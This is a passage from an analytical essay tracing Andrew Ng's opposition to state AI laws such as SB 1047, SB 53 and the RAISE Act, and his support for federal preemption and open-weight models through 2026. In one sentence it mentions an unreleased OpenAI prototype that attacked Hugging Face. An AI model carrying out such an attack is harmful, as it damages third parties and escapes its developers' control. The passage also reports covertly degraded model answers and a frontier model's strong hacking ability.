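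The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the most public campaign. It invests in AI startups and had backed one that Li founded. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI. The firm also claimed that the bill covered fine-tuning regardless of how much it cost, which Brookings calls a misreading. The startup incubator Y Combinator organised a letter with more than 130 founders, who warned that vague language could "kill California tech" (Local News Matters, *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation*, 2024). Meta and Google also wrote to legislators, and companies hired lobbyists to seek changes to the bill.

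Democrats in Congress had more influence with Governor Newsom, a fellow Democrat. Eight members urged him to veto the bill, according to *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024). Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill informed".

Ng could also have mobilised his companies and the startups around AI Fund, but the *Open Letter* asking Newsom for a veto provides no evidence that he did. By mid-September it listed 228 signatures, a few of them duplicates. LeCun signed as a New York University professor, and three people from a16z and its cryptocurrency arm also signed. Ng did not sign, and nobody signed as a representative of AI Fund, DeepLearning.AI, LandingAI, Coursera or Kira Learning. The letter doesn't rule this out, because founders of other startups backed by AI Fund would have signed under those startups'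 names, and people could oppose the bill in other ways, as Ng did.

The bill's opponents differed on what kind of law they wanted. OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate AI instead of the states, while Ng wanted laws against particular abuses and more money for safety research. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told Goldman that the bill's aim of making developers more accountable matched the company's positions, although he thought the bill misunderstood how people develop models. Li has since become an adviser to Newsom on AI governance. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to start an AI company, so Meta's interests no longer explain what he says about open models.

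### Did large AI companies want the bill?

Ng wrote in TIME that some companies with proprietary models had "lobbied intensely" for rules that would hamper open-source competitors. He had been making similar accusations since 2023, and they had some basis that year, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress to regulate AI.

The argument that large AI companies want regulation in order to hold back open models and startups fits SB 1047 badly. OpenAI came out against the bill about a week before Ng's article appeared, and Google opposed it as well. Both sell proprietary models, so by this argument they should have welcomed a law that hurt open ones. Microsoft took no position. Anthropic would not support the early version and asked for changes, and Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* credits it with many of the final amendments. Those amendments made the bill lighter for every company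 it covered, including Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic then told Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk's company xAI did support the bill, and its motives are open to question like anyone else's. But the bill exempted any model that cost less than $100 million to train, which made it poorly suited to keeping out startups.

OpenAI might still have liked a federal law that favoured large companies. That would be a reason to examine a federal proposal, but Ng was writing about a California bill.

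### Why Newsom vetoed it

After the veto, Ng wrote "We won!" in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, his letter in The Batch. Parts of the governor's explanation are close to Ng's argument for regulating applications. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill ignored whether an AI system was making critical decisions or working in a high-risk setting, and imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" if a large model performed them.

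Newsom also warned that small, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone held this view, since opponents had wanted small models left alone. But Ng had come close to it in his Senate argument against compute thresholds, and Newsom also used the point against such thresholds.

Newsom agreed with Wiener about the risk itself. He said that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers must adopt safety protocols, and he disagreed with anyone who thought there was "no problem here to solve." Ng quoted Newsom's call for evidence in his victory letter but left out these statements.

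The resemblance is weak evidence that Ng influenced the veto, because many other people were making the same argument. Several signatories of the veto letter asked Newsom to regulate uses instead of models. Newsom expressed concern about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community" nearly two weeks before the veto, according to the law firm Covington & Burling. Ng had spent the summer warning of this, as had Li, LeCun, a16z and Y Combinator.

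Supporters of the bill attribute its veto to political connections. Relying on anonymous sources among them, Astral Codex Ten says Newsom may have owed more to the investor Ron Conway than to anyone else. Conway had helped organise technology companies against the 2021 attempt to recall Newsom, gave $200,000 to that effort, and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. The blog also names two other wealthy opponents, the investor Reid Hoffman and Y Combinator's Garry Tan, and says a16z may have had less political influence than its noisy campaign suggested. It does not mention Ng. The sources had just lost and were guessing at Newsom's motives, so their account shows that he had reasons to listen to Conway, but not that he vetoed the bill for him.

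Newsom also had his own reasons. He began his veto message by boasting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and several opponents had warned that the bill would drive companies away. But Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

Senate votes against SB 1047 rose from one in May to nine in August, but the bill still passed easily in both houses. Ng's public arguments had not persuaded most legislators, and the decision then went to Governor Gavin Newsom.

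Li is the scientist with the clearest link to Newsom. Lovely, in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, calls national Democrats the industry's most powerful allies and reports that both Pelosi's statement and the congressional letter prominently cited Li's article against the bill. There is no similar link between Ng and the governor. Ng may have helped to make opposition respectable among engineers and founders, but the bill had enough powerful opponents that Newsom could easily have vetoed it without him. In his own letter, Ng thanks eight people by name for their part in the victory and credits Li and her Stanford institute with having "connected with politicians".

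## Open models and state laws since SB 1047

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, legislators elsewhere kept writing their own bills to regulate AI. By mid-2025, state legislatures were considering more than 1,000 of them, according to Tene's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine*. To deal with many of these bills at once, Ng came to favour federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject.

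### The failed moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed President Trump's budget bill with a preemption provision. It would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing almost any law that limited or regulated AI. Proskauer's *Big Beautiful Bill Leaves AI Regulation to States and Localities for Now* quotes the wording, which covered automated decision systems as well as AI models. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision.

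Ng was disappointed. In *How The U.S. "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shape AI Regulation*, his letter in The Batch that month, he argued that a technology is most vulnerable to bad laws while few people understand it. During that time, he said, companies can claim almost anything about its benefits or dangers, the media are poor at checking those claims, and lobbyists use the resulting fear to win rules that hamper open source. He argued that regulators eventually learn better, citing the Senate forum he had taken part in and the EU, which he said had relaxed parts of its AI Act. He thought a moratorium would keep the states from legislating until they had learned too.

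Ng conceded that a ten-year moratorium may have been too long and suggested two years, covering only the most problematic proposals. This narrower version would have suited his views better, since he wants laws against harmful applications and the House text made little distinction between models and the products built with them.

The three state bills Ng discussed make a weak case for any moratorium, because two of them ended in results he liked without help from Congress. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Texas legislators greatly cut back their Responsible AI Governance Act before the governor signed it in June 2025. Ng thought the Texas legislators had made the cuts because they had come to understand AI better. Only New York's RAISE Act still worried him.

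### California and New York

On 29 September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a successor to SB 1047 also written by Senator Wiener (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). The bill follows the report of a working group that Newsom convened after the veto, and an official analysis for the California Assembly describes it as "much narrower than its predecessor".

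SB 53 applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, the same computing threshold as SB 1047. They must publish information about a new model's abilities and risks, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. MultiState (2025) describes these as incidents that injure 50 or more people or do $1 billion of damage. Fines go up to $1 million, and the law protects whistleblowers. It does not require the yearly audits that were in SB 1047.

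Ng does not appear to have said publicly whether he supported SB 53. The nearest thing to a public position is an unsigned comment in The Batch, at the end of *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime*, on SB 53 and three other new California laws. The comment calls them better than SB 1047 but says that some repeat its main mistake by regulating models, and that it "makes no sense" to impose disclosure requirements on a model before anyone knows its applications. Andreessen Horowitz similarly asked California to target harmful uses and not "dictate how technologists build technology".

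This is less of a reversal than it looks, because the mandatory transparency Ng asked the Senate for in 2023 was for large platforms whose products already reached a huge audience. Even so, he might have welcomed two features of SB 53. Its duties grow with the size of the company, as he said they should. It also gives the public information that only developers have, and without that information government experts could hardly write the realistic disaster scenarios he wanted from them.

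Ng publicly opposed the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025. In his July letter, he wrote that it put "ambiguous and unreasonable requirements" on model builders and would hamper open source without making anyone meaningfully safer. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* described it as mainly a transparency bill, though more ambitious than SB 53, and reported that one industry group had spent at least $300,000 that year fighting AI regulation in the state. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the bill's text with SB 53's, word for word, according to Transformer's *We're in the dumbest timeline*. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026. According to the law firm Davis Polk, it takes effect in January 2027 and, like SB 53, puts its heaviest duties on large developers.

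Ng's main practical complaint about state laws is that they form a patchwork that businesses struggle to comply with. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that states could either create that patchwork or converge on similar principles, which might then become a national standard. California and New York have so far converged in their approach to frontier models.

### The executive order and the White House framework

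On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order calling for one "minimally burdensome" national standard in place of 50 state ones. A president cannot override state laws, as Loeb & Loeb's *President Trump's Executive Order on "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) explains, so the order relies on powers the executive branch already has, such as going to court. In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's AI Act, and a Justice Department task force joined the case two weeks later. The state agreed that day to pause enforcement, and three days later the court blocked it entirely, according to Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026). Colorado's legislators then moved to replace the act with a narrower one.

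Ng has no known position on the order. The Colorado case is hard to reconcile with his distinction between technology and application, because the act mainly concerned discrimination by AI systems in applications such as hiring and lending decisions. He had told the Senate that lending software should not discriminate.

The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. It changed no law but urged Congress to adopt a single federal rulebook, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026). Ng endorsed it within days in *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*. He approved of letting states keep control over zoning, general consumer protection and their own use of AI, while federal rules would override state laws that limited AI development.

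Congress has not enacted the framework. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would preempt state AI laws for three years. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reported that the draft covered only laws on AI development, so it is close to the short, limited moratorium Ng had suggested a year earlier. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

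### One bad state, or no rules at all

In the March letter, Ng argued that if "just one of the 50 states" limits AI in an unproductive way, it could stifle development in all of them and perhaps across the world. The argument is sound up to a point. A company trains a model once and offers it everywhere, so it will often find it easier to follow the strictest state's law everywhere than to build a separate version for that state.

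But if one state's bad law can hold back AI everywhere, a good one can also protect people in states that would never have passed it. Ng's argument therefore depends on his expectation that states will pass bad laws, partly because they have fewer resources than the federal government to understand AI. SB 53 has given that expectation little support so far, since California's developers have kept releasing more capable models under it. A law that imposed heavy liability could still hold back AI as he fears.

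Opponents of preemption worry about what protections would remain. *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*, an article from Loyola University Chicago, accepts that a uniform federal framework is a sensible goal but says state laws are currently the only enforceable protection against discrimination, deception and catastrophic misuse by AI. If Congress overrode SB 53 without replacing it, California's developers would no longer have to report critical safety incidents. The gap would affect models still in development, as OpenAI's unreleased prototype was when it attacked Hugging Face. In his March letter, Ng does not ask for a federal safety standard to replace the state laws that preemption would remove.

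Others object to who would decide the fate of state AI laws. The National Conference of State Legislatures said that attempts to override them "undermine the democratic process" and ignore bipartisan work in the states, S&P Global (2025) reported. The privacy group EPIC contends that no president or agency can erase those laws, according to Broadband Breakfast (2026). EPIC's objection applies to the executive order but not to an act of Congress, which is what Ng supports.

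### Ng's letters on open models

Ng's opposition to state laws grew out of an older concern for open-weight models. In *Keep Open Source Free!*, he wrote that he had spoken at two international meetings in San Francisco in November 2023 to argue that governments should not outlaw open-source software or stifle its development. He had already accused some companies and non-profits of exaggerating AI's risks, and he had also noticed a faction in the United States that wanted to slow the spread of open models to keep them from the country's adversaries. Ng said he too would hate to see open models used in unjust wars, but he thought the benefits of a general-purpose technology far outweighed the harm. He added that other countries would suffer most from restrictions because so much of the talent and technology is American.

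Ng also wrote in the letter that few of the senior US officials he spoke to thought extinction a realistic risk, and that the subject tended to make them roll their eyes. European officials worried about it more. He praised the EU's AI Act, which was still under negotiation, for addressing uses of AI such as sorting job applications, but he objected to its reporting requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build on. The final law covers both everyday harms and loss of control, as Constantin noted.

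By 2026 the security argument was harder to dismiss, because Anthropic's Mythos model had proved very good at finding flaws in software. In June the White House responded with an executive order on frontier models. The order strengthens cyber defence and sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with the government. Ng had feared a stifling order, and in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* he called the result "a close call" but a reasonable compromise. As in 2023, he expected flaw-finding AI to favour defenders eventually, but he called the damage that hostile states could do in the meantime a legitimate risk.

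This is a small but real change from 2023, when Ng called regulating the technology ill-advised. The order is aimed at companies that build frontier models, whatever applications the models are used in. He may find the order tolerable because developers share their models voluntarily.

In the same letter, Ng warns against excessive regulation. Many states require hundreds of hours of training before someone can braid hair for money, and he would prefer no rules at all to rules like that. Few people would disagree about hair braiding, since the worst a careless braider can do is spread lice or an infection. Nobody knows the worst the next frontier model could do, so it is harder to judge what a state would give up by not regulating it.

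Later that month, in *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Ng criticized Anthropic and the federal government. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with more safeguards. Ng thought the limits on hacking and bioweapons seemed justified, but he objected that Anthropic also stopped developers from using the model to build competing ones. At first, Anthropic had secretly weakened the model's answers for these developers. After a backlash, it agreed to tell them about the restriction but kept it in place.

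The Commerce Department then required a licence for any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 worldwide. Ng thought the controls were inappropriate. He predicted that other countries would now invest in open models that nobody could take away, much as American limits on chip sales had pushed China to make its own chips.

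By Ng's own account, the federal government cut the world off from a leading AI model. No state law has done anything comparable to AI users. Yet Ng wants the federal government to have the final say over AI development because he thinks it understands the subject better than the states do.

People worried about security see the ability to switch a model off as a protection. As Bengio had argued in the debate over SB 1047, nobody can recall a model after releasing its weights. If the weights of a model as good at hacking as Mythos had been public in June, attackers would have had it too, during the period of exposure that Ng wanted to keep short. Ng did not say in either of his June letters how developers or governments should handle an open model that capable.

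### The open-weights letter

Gardels reports in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* that Ng is also concerned about China supplying the world with open models while American companies mostly produce closed ones. The Batch has since noted that Alibaba now keeps the weights of its best models private too.

In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared an industry letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Earlier that week, news outlets had reported that Trump officials were again considering a ban on Chinese models. *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them*, by the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, reports that the number of company logos on the letter grew from 25 to more than 200. The letter argued for more competition and less control by a handful of closed laboratories. Ng also makes this argument.

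The letter also responded to a dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A White House official had accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building its Kimi K3 model by large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Fable. According to peteridah's *Open-Weight Déjà Vu*, the letter replied that distillation is a legitimate technique and that governments should punish theft directly instead of restricting open models as a class. The Batch had said much the same in June, when it defended distillation but condemned the use of fraudulent accounts to do it.

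*are you there god*, from the newsletter Boys Club, lists Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator among the letter's signatories. Published accounts of the letter do not mention Ng, DeepLearning.AI, LandingAI or AI Fund, although a small company could easily go unmentioned among 200 signatories. Amazon, where Ng is a board member, did not sign.

Anthropic did not sign either, and published its own statement the following Monday. In February it had already accused Moonshot and two other Chinese laboratories of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's answers in more than 16 million exchanges. It argued that models copied this way lack the safeguards of the original and so create a national security risk.

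### The capture charge in 2026

In his March letter, Ng again accused big AI companies of stoking fear to hold back open-source rivals. The following months are a better test of that accusation than SB 1047 was, because the same companies took positions on both safety and open models within a few months of each other.

The charge fits Anthropic best. It sells closed models, did not sign the open-weights letter, and cited safety when it stopped customers from using Fable 5 to build rivals. It also endorsed SB 53. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, and in November he proposed binding rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. Axios reported that David Sacks, a Trump adviser whom Ng had thanked for keeping the June order reasonable, called the plan "regulatory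 capture".

But those rules would apply first to Anthropic and its largest competitors. SB 53 likewise exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its heaviest duties, which weakens the charge that such laws are meant to keep startups out. A narrower version of the charge still holds, because the power to block training could also stop a company that planned to release a frontier model openly, which would hurt the startups that build on open models.

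At the end of November, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that only wanted to handicap its rivals would not start by delaying its own model. The sacrifice was small, however. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

OpenAI and Google do not fit the charge well. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call in September, but both companies had signed the open-weights letter in July. They would hardly have signed it if their warnings were a scheme to suppress open models. Signing was easy, though, since it did not oblige them to release anything.

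Large technology companies lobby for a policy that Ng supports, federal preemption of state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that major firms were increasingly pressing Congress for preemption by May 2026, and OpenAI had asked for nationwide rules when California passed SB 53. Their support doesn't make preemption a bad idea, but Ng cannot treat a large company's support as a reason to distrust a policy without also casting doubt on preemption. The 2026 evidence makes his charge plausible for one restriction on one Anthropic product, but unconvincing as an explanation of why the industry's leaders say they are worried.

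### After the November elections

Preemption was also at stake in the midterm elections. Leading the Future, a network of political spending groups, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from Anthropic and wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI groups spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats.

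Leading the Future had one notable success, in a Democratic primary in New York in June. It spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, who lost despite about $15 million from Public First. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, the candidate it backed most heavily in a competitive race, the Republican Darline Graham, lost South Carolina's Senate seat. Stan also cites a Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either network lost. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side favoured by AI and cryptocurrency groups had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. White counts the two industries together, so the figure is weak evidence about AI money alone.

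Voters seem to have thought more about data centres than about extinction. They rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, Stan reports, and Graham's opponent had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also credits opposition to data centres with shaping key races as Democrats won control of Congress.

The new Congress meets in January 2027. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy*, expects its members to want heavy regulation but notes that any bill must survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the patchwork of state laws will outlast the election but that a federal standard is now possible.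 The most likely way to get one past both Congress and Trump is a trade in which states give up some power over AI development and developers accept national safety duties. This trade would give Ng the preemption he has asked for, but also the kind of rules on models that he has opposed since 2023.
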